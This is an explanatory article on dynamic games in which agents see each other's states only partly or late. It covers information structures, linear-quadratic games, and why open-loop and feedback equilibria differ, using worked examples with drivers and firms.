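# Dynamic games in which agents see one another only partly or late

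## What is a dynamic game in which agents see only part of the state?

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, each with its own objective, who act repeatedly on a situation that changes as they act. Examples include drivers sharing a road and rival firms in a market. The theory is most complete for two extreme cases, in which either everyone sees everything at every moment or nobody sees anything after the start. Most real situations fall between these extremes. A driver may see the car ahead but not the one beyond it, or learn a neighbour's position half a second late, and sensible driving then depends on who can see whom.

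Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, defined dynamic games in continuous time, as part of work at the RAND Corporation that mostly concerned pursuit, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, dropped that assumption and allowed any number of agents whose aims conflict only in part. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, dates the modern field from their work. The concern with what each agent knows owes much to control engineering. In a standard class of noisy control problems, linear rules are optimal when one station with perfect memory makes every decision. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that they may not be optimal when there is no such station.

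### Three drivers

*Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) describes a green car whose driver wants to overtake a slow blue truck on a two-way road. A brown car is approaching from the other direction, and the truck blocks the view between the two cars. The green car's driver has to decide how to pass without being able to see the brown car, and once the green car appears, the brown car's driver will have to decide whether to swerve.

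The three drivers are the agents. The state $x_t$ is whatever determines, together with their actions, what happens next: here the positions and speeds of all three vehicles at time $t$. It splits into one part per agent, $x_t = (x_t^1, x_t^2, x_t^3)$, with the agent's number on top and the time below. An action $u_t^i$ is what driver $i$ does with the pedals and the wheel during one step, and the dynamics turn the present state and everybody's actions into the next state:

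$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t^1, u_t^2, u_t^3).$$

Each agent also has a cost $J^i$, summed over a fixed number $T$ of steps. The green driver's cost might include the time lost behind the truck, some fuel and a very heavy penalty for getting close to other vehicles. That penalty depends on where other people drive, so the green driver cannot work out the best course without some idea of what they will do.

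A strategy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. "Brake in the fourth second" is an action. "Brake whenever a car is in my lane less than 100 metres ahead, otherwise hold speed" is a strategy (or the relevant piece of one), and it covers situations that may never come up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Writing $\gamma^i$ for agent $i$'s strategy, $\gamma^{-i}$ for everyone else's, and a star for the equilibrium ones, the condition is

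$$J^i(\gamma^{i*}, \gamma^{-i*}) \le J^i(\gamma^i, \gamma^{-i*})$$

for every agent $i$ and every strategy $\gamma^i$ open to it. Starr and Ho put it in words: each agent's strategy is the best one on the assumption that the others are "holding fast" to theirs.

When one agent considers deviating, the others' rules stay fixed, but their actions may change. Suppose the brown driver uses the braking rule above, and in equilibrium the green driver stays behind the truck, so the brown car never brakes. To test whether the green driver would gain by pulling out, we keep the brown driver's rule fixed, so the brown car brakes when the green car enters its lane. Keeping the brown driver's *action* fixed, at a steady speed, would be a different test, in which the cars collide, and the answer could well differ. The two tests agree only if the brown driver cannot react, which is why the equilibrium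 can depend on what agents see even when nothing on the road is random.

An equilibrium also need not be good for anyone. In the prisoners' dilemma, which Starr and Ho use as an example, two agents lose 2 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector loses 1 and the other agent loses 10. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The definition requires only that no agent can reduce its own loss by changing its strategy alone, so the total loss can be higher than it needs to be.

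### What an information structure specifies

The information structure lists what each agent knows each time it acts. In *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, Mahajan, Martins and colleagues write what agent $i$ knows at time $t$ as a set $I_t^i$ and a strategy as a map from that set to an action, $u_t^i = \gamma_t^i(I_t^i)$. They are writing about teams, whose members share one cost, but the same notation applies to games. The information structure determines which strategies count as "open to" an agent in the Nash condition. A driver who cannot see the brown car has no strategy that depends on where that car is, which limits both the changes the driver could try and the reactions that others must take into account.

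In some dynamic games, an agent sees some parts of the state and not others. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies what agents see by pairs. At any step, two agents see each other, neither sees the other, only the first sees the second, or only the second sees the first. Three drivers make three pairs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible patterns at each step, and the pattern may change from one step to the next. Engineers choose among such patterns when they design platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. In the basic layout of *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), each vehicle receives the desired acceleration of the one directly ahead. One variant adds the leader's desired acceleration, and another adds those of several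 vehicles ahead.

Information can also arrive late. Under $n$-step delayed sharing, each agent gets its own observations immediately and everyone else's $n$ steps later. With a delay of two steps, each driver at time 5 knows all three drivers' observations and actions up to time 3, which form the common information. Each driver's private information is its own readings at times 4 and 5 and its own action at time 4. With a delay of one step, as in one of the games in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012), only the latest reading is private. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) handles a delay of $d$ steps by adding every agent's last $d$ observations to the state. The delay then becomes partial observation of a larger state, and the differences between what agents know grow with $d$.

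Then there is noise. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, give each agent a reading

$$y_t^i = C_t^i x_t + v_t^i,$$

where the matrix $C_t^i$ picks out the parts or mixtures of the state that the agent's sensor responds to, and $v_t^i$ is a random error. A sensor that reports only vehicle 2's position has a $C$ with a single 1 in it and zeros elsewhere. Setting $v$ to zero gives partial sight without noise.

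The last shortfall, which is less visible in the formulas, is that an agent may not know what the others can see. Most of the theory assumes that it does. S K and colleagues let every agent know the whole who-sees-whom pattern from the start. In the game of Guan and colleagues, both agents know each other's sensors, meaning the matrices and the size of the errors, but not each other's readings. Even so, each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil assume that when the view is blocked, it is blocked for everybody, and that every driver can tell. These are strong assumptions on a real road, where the brown driver can only guess how far round the truck the green driver can see. But without some assumption of this kind, an agent could not even write down the set of rules that another agent has to choose from.

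The information structure also includes what each agent remembers. Agents with perfect recall remember everything they have observed, while others may know only their latest observation. Even without noise, this difference substantially affects how many equilibria there are.

The structures that come up most often differ as follows.

| Information structure | What agent $i$ knows when it acts at time $t$ | On the road |
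|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The initial state $x_1$ | Every driver looks once, at the start |
| Feedback | The whole current state $x_t$ | Every vehicle broadcasts its position and speed without lag |
| Interleaved | Its own state and those of some other agents, possibly different ones at each step | The truck driver sees both cars; the car drivers see only the truck |
| Cyclic observation | Agent 1: $x_t^1, x_t^2$. Agent 2: $x_t^2, x_t^3$. Agent 3: $x_t^3, x_t^1$ | Three vehicles on a roundabout, each driver watching the one ahead |
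| $n$-step delayed sharing | Its own observations and actions so far, and everyone's up to time $t-n$ | The vehicles exchange their logs over a slow radio link |

Gupta and Fridovich-Keil compare open-loop play to playing blindfolded. Their structure alternates between the first two rows. While the truck blocks the view, drivers rely on the state they saw when the blockage began, and once it clears they see everything again. In 1975, Başar studied a fixed mixture in which some agents see the state throughout and the rest see only its initial value. Interleaved information is more general than either, since the set of visible vehicles can differ between drivers and between steps. Of the 64 patterns for three drivers, one is feedback and two are rings, one for each direction around the circle. The pattern in which no driver sees any other is equivalent to open-loop play, provided each vehicle's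 motion depends only on its own driver. If one vehicle could push another, a driver would learn something about the others from being pushed.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Nearly all the exact results concern linear-quadratic (LQ) games. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the actions, and costs are sums of squares and products:

$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + \sum_j B_t^j u_t^j,$$

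$$J^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( x_t^\top Q_t^i x_t + \sum_j u_t^{j\top} R_t^{ij} u_t^j \Big) + x_{T+1}^\top Q_{T+1}^i x_{T+1}.$$

The matrix $A_t$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and $B_t^j$ describes how agent $j$'s action shifts it. $Q_t^i$ contains the penalty weights agent $i$ places on deviations of the state from zero, and $R_t^{ij}$ contains those it places on agent $j$'s actions. The matrix $R_t^{ii}$ must be positive definite, so that any nonzero action carries a penalty for the agent that takes it; otherwise agents could act without limit and without penalty. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in the dynamics or the observations, the game becomes an LQG game.

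For three vehicles in one lane, let each position be a single number and each action a displacement, so that $x_{t+1}^i = x_t^i + u_t^i$. A cost for the first driver, on the pattern that S K and colleagues use, could have these terms at each step:

$$(x_t^1 - g)^2 + r\,(u_t^1)^2 + q\,(x_t^2 - x_t^1 - 25)^2.$$

The driver wants to reach position $g$, avoid large movements, which are penalised with weight $r$, and have vehicle 2 be 25 metres ahead. If vehicle 2 is only 20 metres ahead, the last term is $25q$. Targets such as $g$ and the 25 metres add linear terms to the general formula, which change the algebra very little. In the example of S K and colleagues, each agent's cost includes a gap term for both of the others, even the one it cannot see, because the model specifies costs separately from observations. Mohapatra (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled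 Affine Inequality Constraints*, uses costs of the same family for a platoon whose leader tracks a set speed while the followers match the vehicle ahead and keep a gap.

This is a crude description of driving, because the squared gap term penalizes a driver as much for being 5 metres too far back as for being 5 metres too close. But the derivative of a quadratic is linear, so finding a best action only requires solving linear equations. LQ games are also used to solve more complicated games. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil handle nonlinear dynamics and more realistic cost functions by solving a sequence of LQ games, each an approximation around the path that the previous one produced.

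### Two ways to solve a two-step problem

Two techniques do most of the work on such games, and both are easiest to follow with a single agent. A lone driver is 3 metres to the right of the lane's centre and has two steps in which to correct:

$$x_2 = x_1 + u_1, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + u_2, \qquad x_1 = 3.$$

The cost is $u_1^2 + u_2^2 + x_3^2$, which increases with the amount of steering and with the final distance from the centre. (The raised 2s are squares, not agent numbers, because there is only one agent.)

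Backward induction starts with the last decision. At that point $x_2$ is given, and the driver minimises $u_2^2 + (x_2 + u_2)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2u_2 + 2(x_2 + u_2) = 0$, so $u_2 = -x_2/2$, which corrects half of the remaining offset. The cost from there on is $x_2^2/4 + x_2^2/4 = x_2^2/2$. The driver therefore chooses $u_1$ to minimise $u_1^2 + (3 + u_1)^2/2$, where the second term is the remaining cost if the second move is the best possible. The derivative, $2u_1 + 3 + u_1$, is zero at $u_1 = -1$. The car moves to $x_2 = 2$, the driver then chooses $u_2 = -1$, and the car finishes at $x_3 = 1$. The total cost is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

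The same calculation works for any number of steps. If the cost from the next step on is $p$ times the square of the offset, then the best action now is $-p/(1+p)$ times the present offset, and the cost from the present step on is $p/(1+p)$ times its square. Working backward from $p = 1$ at the end gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, so the total cost is $x_1^2/3 = 3$. This backward recursion is the simplest instance of a Riccati equation. In larger LQ problems $p$ becomes a matrix, and in games there is one such matrix per agent.

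The second technique treats the whole plan at once. The driver picks $u_1$, $u_2$ and $x_3$ together, subject to the constraint $x_3 = 3 + u_1 + u_2$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ puts a price on that constraint, and the two combine in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + x_3^2 + \lambda\,(x_3 - 3 - u_1 - u_2).$$

At the optimum, the Lagrangian's derivatives in $u_1$, $u_2$ and $x_3$ are all zero, which gives $u_1 = u_2 = \lambda/2$ and $x_3 = -\lambda/2$. Substituting these into the constraint gives $-\lambda/2 = 3 + \lambda$, so $\lambda = -2$, and the actions are again $-1$ and $-1$ with a cost of 3. The zero derivatives and the constraint together are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. The size of $\lambda$ is the rate at which the lowest cost rises as the car starts farther away. If the car starts at 3.1 instead of 3, the lowest cost rises to $3.1^2/3$,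 about 3.2, which is an increase of about 2 per extra metre. $\lambda$ is negative only because of the sign we gave the constraint in the Lagrangian.

Backward induction gives a rule, $u_2 = -x_2/2$ for every $x_2$, whereas the multiplier method gives two numbers. If a gust pushes the car to 2.6 after the first step, the rule gives $-1.3$ and a remaining cost of 3.38, while keeping to the planned $-1$ gives a remaining cost of 3.56. A lone driver can correct the plan by solving the multiplier problem again from 2.6, and doing so from every possible position recovers the rule. Starr and Ho (1968) note in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* that the two kinds of solution therefore describe the same behaviour when there is one agent and no noise, but not when there are several agents.

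When there are several agents, each has its own Lagrangian. If others can see an agent's moves, that agent's problem has a further kind of constraint in addition to those for the dynamics. In agent 1's problem, for example, agent 2's later action must equal the action that agent 2's rule gives for what agent 2 observes at that time. S K and colleagues give each such constraint its own multiplier, which measures what agent 2's reaction is worth to agent 1.

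## Why does the equilibrium depend on what agents see, even when nothing is random?

Even without noise, the open-loop and feedback versions of a game usually have different equilibrium paths, although observation seems redundant. An agent who knows the starting state, the dynamics and everyone's equilibrium strategies can compute the entire path before anyone moves, so it has already predicted whatever it sees later.

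The prediction is right only as long as everyone follows the equilibrium. Like the overtaking driver, an agent considers how each alternative would turn out given the others' rules, and others who can see a change may react to it. No one deviates in equilibrium, but the reactions to possible deviations affect which actions are worth taking, and therefore the path.

### One move each

Agent 1 picks a number $u$, and agent 2 then picks a number $v$. Their costs are

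$$J^1 = (u-1)^2 + v^2, \qquad J^2 = (v-u)^2 + v^2.$$

The numbers could be the advertising budgets of two firms. Firm 1 would ideally spend 1, and firm 2's advertising hurts it. Firm 2 wants to match firm 1's budget but would also like to spend nothing.

If agent 2 cannot see $u$, it must choose $v$ based on the $u$ it expects. The derivative of its cost, $2(v-u) + 2v$, is zero at $v = u/2$. Agent 1 knows that its choice of $u$ cannot affect $v$, so it treats $v^2$ as a constant and picks $u = 1$. Agent 2 expects this and picks $v = 0.5$. Agent 1's cost is 0.25 and agent 2's is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

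If agent 2 sees $u$ before choosing, $v = u/2$ becomes a rule that applies to every $u$. Agent 1 now minimises $(u-1)^2 + u^2/4$, whose derivative, $2(u-1) + u/2$, is zero at $u = 0.8$. Agent 2 replies with 0.4, and the costs are 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. (Other rules for agent 2 support other equilibria, but $v = u/2$ is the only one that is best for agent 2 after every $u$.)

When agent 2 looks, it sees 0.8, which it could have worked out in advance. The equilibrium moves because agent 1 knows that agent 2 would also have noticed anything else. The difference shows up in agent 1's cost for actions it might consider:

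| Agent 1 picks | Agent 2 cannot see $u$ and plays 0.5 | Agent 2 sees $u$ and plays $u/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $u = 0.8$ | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| $u = 0.6$ | 0.41 | 0.25 |

If agent 2 could not see, the pair (0.8, 0.4) would not be an equilibrium either. Agent 1 would raise $u$ to 1 because, with agent 2 staying at 0.4, this would lower agent 1's cost from 0.20 to 0.16.

### The price of a reaction

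A Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer and also measures how much agent 2's reaction matters. Let agent 1 choose both $u$ and $v$, subject to the constraint $v - u/2 = 0$, which says that agent 2 will follow its rule. With a multiplier $\psi$ on that constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$(u-1)^2 + v^2 + \psi\,(v - u/2).$$

Its derivatives in $u$ and $v$ are zero when $2(u-1) - \psi/2 = 0$ and $2v + \psi = 0$. The second equation gives $\psi = -2v$, which equals $-u$ by the constraint. The first then becomes $2(u-1) + u/2 = 0$, so $u = 0.8$, $v = 0.4$ and $\psi = -0.8$.

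The size of $\psi$, 0.8, is the rate at which agent 1's lowest cost would rise if agent 2's rule gave slightly larger replies. (The minus sign again comes only from how we wrote the constraint.) With the rule $v = u/2 + 0.01$, for example, that lowest cost is about 0.208 instead of 0.20. Each extra unit of $u$ raises $v$ by half a unit, so agent 2's reaction adds half of 0.8, or 0.4, to agent 1's cost. At $u = 0.8$, moving closer to 1 lowers agent 1's own term by exactly 0.4 per unit, so agent 1 stops there. When agent 2 cannot see $u$, its reply does not change with $u$, so agent 1 chooses $u = 1$.

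When agent 2 can see agent 1's action, agent 1's first-order condition has an extra term, equal to the slope of agent 2's rule (here 1/2) times the marginal loss to agent 1 from agent 2's action (here 0.8). If either factor is zero, the condition is the same whether or not agent 2 can see agent 1's action.

Solving the open-loop game again after every step works for a lone driver, but it does not replace this calculation here, because it updates what the agents know about the state while each still assumes the other will not react. Agent 1 solves the open-loop game and picks $u = 1$. Agent 2 observes the resulting state, solves the rest of the game and picks 0.5. Had agent 1 picked 0.8, agent 2 would have picked 0.4. Agent 1 ignored this reaction when it chose, so its loss is 0.25 when it could have been 0.20. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and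 colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which open-loop and feedback paths differ widely even when agents keep re-solving in this way.

### The same two problems over many steps

In a game with $T$ steps, let $g_t^i$ be agent $i$'s cost at step $t$ and $g_{T+1}^i$ its cost for the final state, and let $u_t^{-i}$ stand for the other agents' actions. In the open-loop game, agent $i$ chooses its whole list of actions, from $u_1^i$ to $u_T^i$, to minimise the total of these costs, subject to

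$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t^i, u_t^{-i}), \quad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Each agent treats the others' actions as fixed lists of numbers, and the dynamics are the only constraints. There is only one problem per agent, but we have to solve them together because each agent's list appears in everybody else's problem. For the LQ case without further constraints, Benenati and Grammatico (2026) observe in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities* that the open-loop equilibrium coincides with the solution of an ordinary one-agent LQ control problem in a larger state space.

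For the feedback game, write $\pi_s^{-i}$ for the rules that the other agents use at step $s$. In the form that S K and colleagues use, agent $i$ at step $t$ minimises its cost from $t$ onward, subject to

$$x_{s+1} = f_s(x_s, u_s^i, u_s^{-i}), \quad s = t, \dots, T,$$

$$u_s^{-i} = \pi_s^{-i}(x_s), \quad s = t+1, \dots, T.$$

The second line generalizes $v - u/2 = 0$. It starts at $t+1$ because nobody can react to a move at the moment it is made. The others' later actions now depend on the state in agent $i$'s problem, so when agent $i$ changes the state, it also changes those actions. The rules in the second line come from the others' own later problems, which in turn contain agent $i$'s rules for still later steps. There is now one problem for each agent at each step, instead of one per agent, and each is nested inside the earlier ones.

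Backward induction unpacks the nesting. Let $V_t^i(x)$ be what agent $i$ will pay from step $t$ on if the state is $x$ and everyone follows the equilibrium rules. This is agent $i$'s value function, and at the end it is simply the final cost, $V_{T+1}^i = g_{T+1}^i$. At step $t$, in each possible state $x$, the agents play a one-step game in which agent $i$'s cost is

$$g_t^i(x, u_t^i, u_t^{-i}) + V_{t+1}^i\big(f_t(x, u_t^i, u_t^{-i})\big).$$

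Solving that small game for every $x$ gives the equilibrium actions, which are the rules $\pi_t^i$, and the resulting costs, which are the value functions $V_t^i$ for the next round of the calculation. In the budget example, agent 1's value function after its own move is $u^2/4$, the term that made $u$ less than 1.

The calculation covers every state, including those that nobody expects to reach, so no agent would want to abandon its rule after a deviation. Game theorists call this property subgame perfection. According to *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020), a feedback equilibrium has this property and adjusts when the state changes, whereas an open-loop equilibrium does not adjust.

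In LQ games the value functions are quadratic, $V_t^i(x) = x^\top Z_t^i x$, and the rules are linear, $u_t^i = -K_t^i x_t$. The matrix $K_t^i$, called a gain, says how strongly agent $i$ responds to each part of the state. Take matrices $A$, $B^i$, $Q^i$ and $R^i$ that do not change over time, and suppose that each agent pays only for its own actions. If everyone follows the rules, the state moves by $x_{t+1} = F_t x_t$ with $F_t = A - \sum_j B^j K_t^j$. The equations that Chiu and colleagues use for the feedback equilibrium can then be rearranged into

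$$R^i K_t^i = B^{i\top} Z_{t+1}^i F_t, \qquad Z_t^i = Q^i + \Big(A - \sum_{j \neq i} B^j K_t^j\Big)^{\!\top} Z_{t+1}^i F_t,$$

starting from $Z_{T+1}^i = Q^i$. These are coupled Riccati equations. Every agent's gain depends on $F_t$, which contains all the gains, so at each step we solve one linear system for all of them and then update the cost matrices. For a lone agent the sum disappears, and what remains is the matrix version of the recursion that gave the lone driver's costs of 1, 1/2, 1/3.

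The open-loop equilibrium satisfies nearly the same equations. With $L$ in place of $K$, $M$ in place of $Z$, and $G_t = A - \sum_j B^j L_t^j$, they read

$$R^i L_t^i = B^{i\top} M_{t+1}^i G_t, \qquad M_t^i = Q^i + A^\top M_{t+1}^i G_t,$$

again starting from $M_{T+1}^i = Q^i$. The one difference is the missing sum over the other agents, which contained their reactions to the state. $-L_t^i x_t$ is agent $i$'s planned action at the state it predicts for time $t$, and it carries out that action even if the actual state turns out to be different.

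### Zero-sum games, where reactions have no price

In a zero-sum game, one agent's loss is the other's gain, so a single function $J$ describes both costs. Let agent 1 minimise and agent 2 maximise

$$J = (u-1)^2 + 2uv - v^2.$$

For any given $u$, agent 2's best choice is $v = u$. If agent 2 cannot see $u$, agent 1 treats $v$ as fixed and sets the derivative of $J$ with respect to $u$, $2(u-1) + 2v$, to zero. Combined with $v = u$, this gives $u = v = 0.5$. If agent 2 can see $u$, agent 1 minimises $(u-1)^2 + u^2$, which also gives $u = v = 0.5$. In both cases $J = 0.5$.

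Agent 2's rule has a slope of 1, a stronger reaction than in the budget example, but it does not change the path. Agent 2 picks the $v$ at which the derivative of its own cost is zero. Agent 1's cost is the negative of agent 2's, so its derivative in $v$ is zero at the same point. Agent 1 therefore gains nothing, to first order, from a small change in agent 2's reply. In the budget game the two costs were not opposites, and agent 1 could gain by moving agent 2 towards a smaller $v$.

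Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025) carry this argument backward through time in *More Information is Not Always Better*. At the last step, each agent's action makes its own derivative zero, which makes the other agent's multiplier on that action zero. The conditions for the previous step then take the same form as in the open-loop game, and the two agents' multipliers on the dynamics are equal and opposite. The same reasoning therefore applies at that step and at every earlier one. Because every multiplier on a reaction is zero, the feedback KKT conditions reduce to the open-loop ones.

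The agreement holds only on the path, and agent 2's rule still matters off it. If agent 1 deviates to $u = 0.7$, its loss $J$ is 0.54 when agent 2 cannot see the deviation and 0.58 when agent 2 can. Agent 2's reaction affects $J$, but only by an amount that grows with the square of the deviation.

For LQ games the result is much older. Gupta and colleagues summarise it from the standard textbook by Başar and Olsder: when a two-agent zero-sum LQ game has a unique open-loop equilibrium and a unique feedback equilibrium, both produce the same path. A unique open-loop equilibrium guarantees a unique feedback one, but the reverse is false, and a small game shows why. Agent 2 pushes a car $w$ metres away from the centre of its lane, and agent 1 then steers it by $u$. Agent 1 minimises and agent 2 maximises

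$$J = (w+u)^2 + u^2 - 0.75\,w^2,$$

where the last term is the effort that agent 2 puts into pushing. If agent 1 sees the push, it steers back half of it, $u = -w/2$, and $J$ becomes $0.5w^2 - 0.75w^2 = -0.25w^2$. Agent 2 can then do no better than $w = 0$. If agent 1 cannot see the push, $u$ is some fixed number, and $J$ grows like $0.25w^2$ as the push gets larger. Agent 2 always wants to push harder, so there is no open-loop equilibrium for the feedback path to coincide with.

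Outside the LQ class, the textbook result requires an equilibrium that is "strongly unique", meaning that it is the only one and each agent's strategy in it is the only best response to the other's. This is usually impossible to verify in nonlinear games. Algorithms for such games search for local equilibria, from which no agent gains by a *small* change, and there may be several of them. Gupta and colleagues show that a weaker, first-order version of the result still holds. In a two-agent zero-sum game with smooth costs and nonlinear dynamics, the path of any local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. This is useful because open-loop equilibria take much less computation to find.

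They also state a stronger result: if a local feedback equilibrium satisfies the second-order sufficiency conditions, which say roughly that each agent's cost curves upward around it, then its path is a local open-loop equilibrium. The lane-pushing game is a counterexample. Agent 2's cost, $-J$, curves upward around $w = 0$, as $0.25w^2$, when agent 1 reacts, so the feedback conditions hold. When agent 1 keeps to $u = 0$, the cost curves downward, as $-0.25w^2$, and even a tiny push lowers it. The proof drops the requirement that reactions follow the rules because its multiplier is zero. But a zero multiplier removes only the first-order effect of a reaction, and the reaction can still change the curvature, which is second-order. The conclusion also requires each agent's cost to curve upward when the other's planned actions stay fixed.

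Another of their theorems allows limits on actions, such as a maximum braking force. An agent at its limit might lower its cost by going further, so the derivative of its cost with respect to its action need not be zero, and the action's marginal effect on the other agent's cost need not be zero either. But in that case a small change in the state leaves the action at its limit. The slope of the agent's rule is therefore zero, and the state has no marginal effect on the other agent's cost through that rule. The theorem excludes the borderline case in which an action is at its limit but the agent would not gain by going further. Gupta and colleagues note that the pattern may fail under more general constraints on states and actions.

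### How far apart the equilibria can be

When the agents' interests conflict only in part, prices are generally not zero and the two paths differ. Chiu and colleagues bound the gap between the paths for LQ games in which each agent's action moves only its own part of the state, as when each driver controls one car. An agent's cost may depend on every agent's state, but the only action it depends on is the agent's own.

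With such dynamics, agent $i$ can affect agent $j$'s state only by provoking a reaction. If nobody can react, agent $i$ has no way to change the terms in its cost that involve the others' states alone, and it can ignore them. In the budget example, deleting $v^2$ from agent 1's cost makes agent 1 choose $u = 1$ even when agent 2 can see, which is the open-loop answer. Chiu and colleagues do the same to the matrices. They keep the rows of $Q^i$ that belong to agent $i$'s own state and set all the others to zero, which gives a modified matrix $\tilde Q^i$. If agent 1's cost is $(x^1 - x^2)^2$, for instance, then

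$$Q^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde Q^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The modified matrix is not symmetric, so it does not describe a proper cost, but the feedback Riccati equations still make sense with it. Chiu and colleagues prove that their solution is the open-loop equilibrium of the original game. This is because the sum over reactions in the equations above contributes nothing when the other agents' rows are zero.

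Comparing open-loop and feedback play therefore amounts to asking how much the feedback gains change when $\tilde Q^i$ replaces $Q^i$. If they do not change at all, the two paths are identical from every starting state. Otherwise, let $\epsilon$ be the largest change in any agent's matrix, measured as $\|\tilde Q^i - Q^i\|$, where the double bars give the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Stack the agents' equations for their gains into one linear system, $P_t K_t = S_t$. Then

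$$\|L_t - K_t\| \;\le\; \frac{\|P_t^{-1}\|}{1 - \|P_t^{-1}\|\,p_t}\,\big(\|K_t\|\,p_t + s_t\big),$$

$$p_t = \sqrt{N}\,\|B\|^2 z_{t+1}, \qquad s_t = \sqrt{N}\,\|A\|\,\|B\|\,z_{t+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $B$ collects all the $B^i$ side by side, and $z_{t+1}$ bounds how much the cost matrices $Z_{t+1}^i$ change. A further recursion carries this bound backward from $z_{T+1} = \epsilon$, so errors can build up towards the start of the game. The inequality holds as long as $\|P_t^{-1}\|\,p_t$ stays below 1. The other assumptions are that state costs are never negative, that any nonzero action has a positive cost for the agent that takes it, and that the linear systems for both equilibria can be solved, which makes each equilibrium unique.

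The bound is sometimes far too high. At the last step no agent has time to react, so $L_T = K_T$, yet the formula gives a positive number whenever $\epsilon$ is positive. The gap can also be zero at every step. Suppose agent 1's state cost is $(x^1)^2 + b\,(x^2)^2$ and agent 2's is $(x^2)^2 + b\,(x^1)^2$. The modification deletes both terms with $b$, so $\epsilon = b$, which can be arbitrarily large. But neither agent's best action depends on the other's state, so the two equilibria coincide.

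Chiu and colleagues test the formula on a ten-step game with two agents, in which actions carry a weight of 300 and states a weight of 1. The bound is close to the actual change in the gains near the end of the game and differs clearly from it only near the start. However, they change the state weights by 0.1 instead of deleting rows. The test therefore measures how well the formula predicts the effect of a small change in costs, and is weaker evidence about the gap between open-loop and feedback play.

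To measure the gap itself, Chiu and colleagues sampled 10,000 two-agent games of ten steps, with random state costs and everything else fixed. They examined two of these games more closely, one chosen for a small difference in gains and the other for a large one. Relative to the initial state, the open-loop and feedback paths stayed within 0.5% of each other in the first game and differed by up to 300% in the second. These figures show how wide the range is, but not what is typical. Many of the sampled games combined a large $\epsilon$ with a tiny gap, as in the example with $b$, so $\epsilon$ alone cannot provide a useful lower bound on the gap. When the dynamics also varied, at least one game had a large gap despite a small $\epsilon$, and gaps were larger on average when the two agents' dynamics differed more.

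Chiu and colleagues wanted to know which games justify the extra work of computing a feedback equilibrium. Their bound does not fully answer this question in practice, because evaluating it requires $K_t$ and $P_t$, which come from the feedback solution. The bound is more useful for explaining the gap, which comes from the parts of each agent's cost that the agent can influence only through other agents' reactions.

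## How is an equilibrium found when each agent watches only the next one in a ring?

In a ring of three, agent 1 watches agent 2, agent 2 watches agent 3, and agent 3 watches agent 1. Each agent sees part of the state but not all of it, so neither the open-loop nor the feedback equations apply. An agent's move also affects what that agent later sees. Agent 3 reacts to agent 1's move, agent 2 reacts to agent 3's, and agent 1 eventually sees agent 2's reaction.

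### One lap around the ring

The smallest game with this property has four moves. Agent 1 picks a number $a$. Agent 3 sees $a$ and picks $c$. Agent 2 sees $c$ but not $a$, and picks $b$. Finally agent 1 sees $b$ and picks $d$. The costs are

$$J^1 = (a-1)^2 + (d-b)^2 + d^2, \qquad J^3 = (c-a)^2 + b^2, \qquad J^2 = (b-c)^2 + d^2.$$

Every agent wants to match the number it has just seen. Agents 3 and 2 also want the number picked right after theirs to be small, while agent 1 wants its opening move to be 1 and its closing move to be small.

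We solve the game backward from the last move, where agent 1 minimises $(d-b)^2 + d^2$, which gives $d = b/2$. Agent 2 knows this and minimises $(b-c)^2 + b^2/4$, so $b = 0.8c$. Agent 3 then minimises $(c-a)^2 + 0.64c^2$, so $c = a/1.64$. Under these three rules, $b$ is about $0.488a$, and agent 1's later cost $(d-b)^2 + d^2$ equals $b^2/2$, or about $0.119a^2$. At its first move, agent 1 therefore minimises $(a-1)^2 + 0.119a^2$, which gives $a = 0.894$ and $J^1 = 0.106$.

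If no agent sees anything, each treats the other numbers as fixed. Then $a = 1$, $c = 1$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, and agent 1's cost is 0.5. Removing only one link from the full ring at a time shows what each link contributes.

| Who sees the previous move | $a$ | $c$ | $b$ | $d$ | $J^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.894 | 0.545 | 0.436 | 0.218 | 0.106 |
| Everyone except agent 1, who does not see $b$ | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
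| Everyone except agent 3, who does not see $a$ | 1 | 0.610 | 0.488 | 0.244 | 0.119 |
| Everyone except agent 2, who does not see $c$ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.320 |
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

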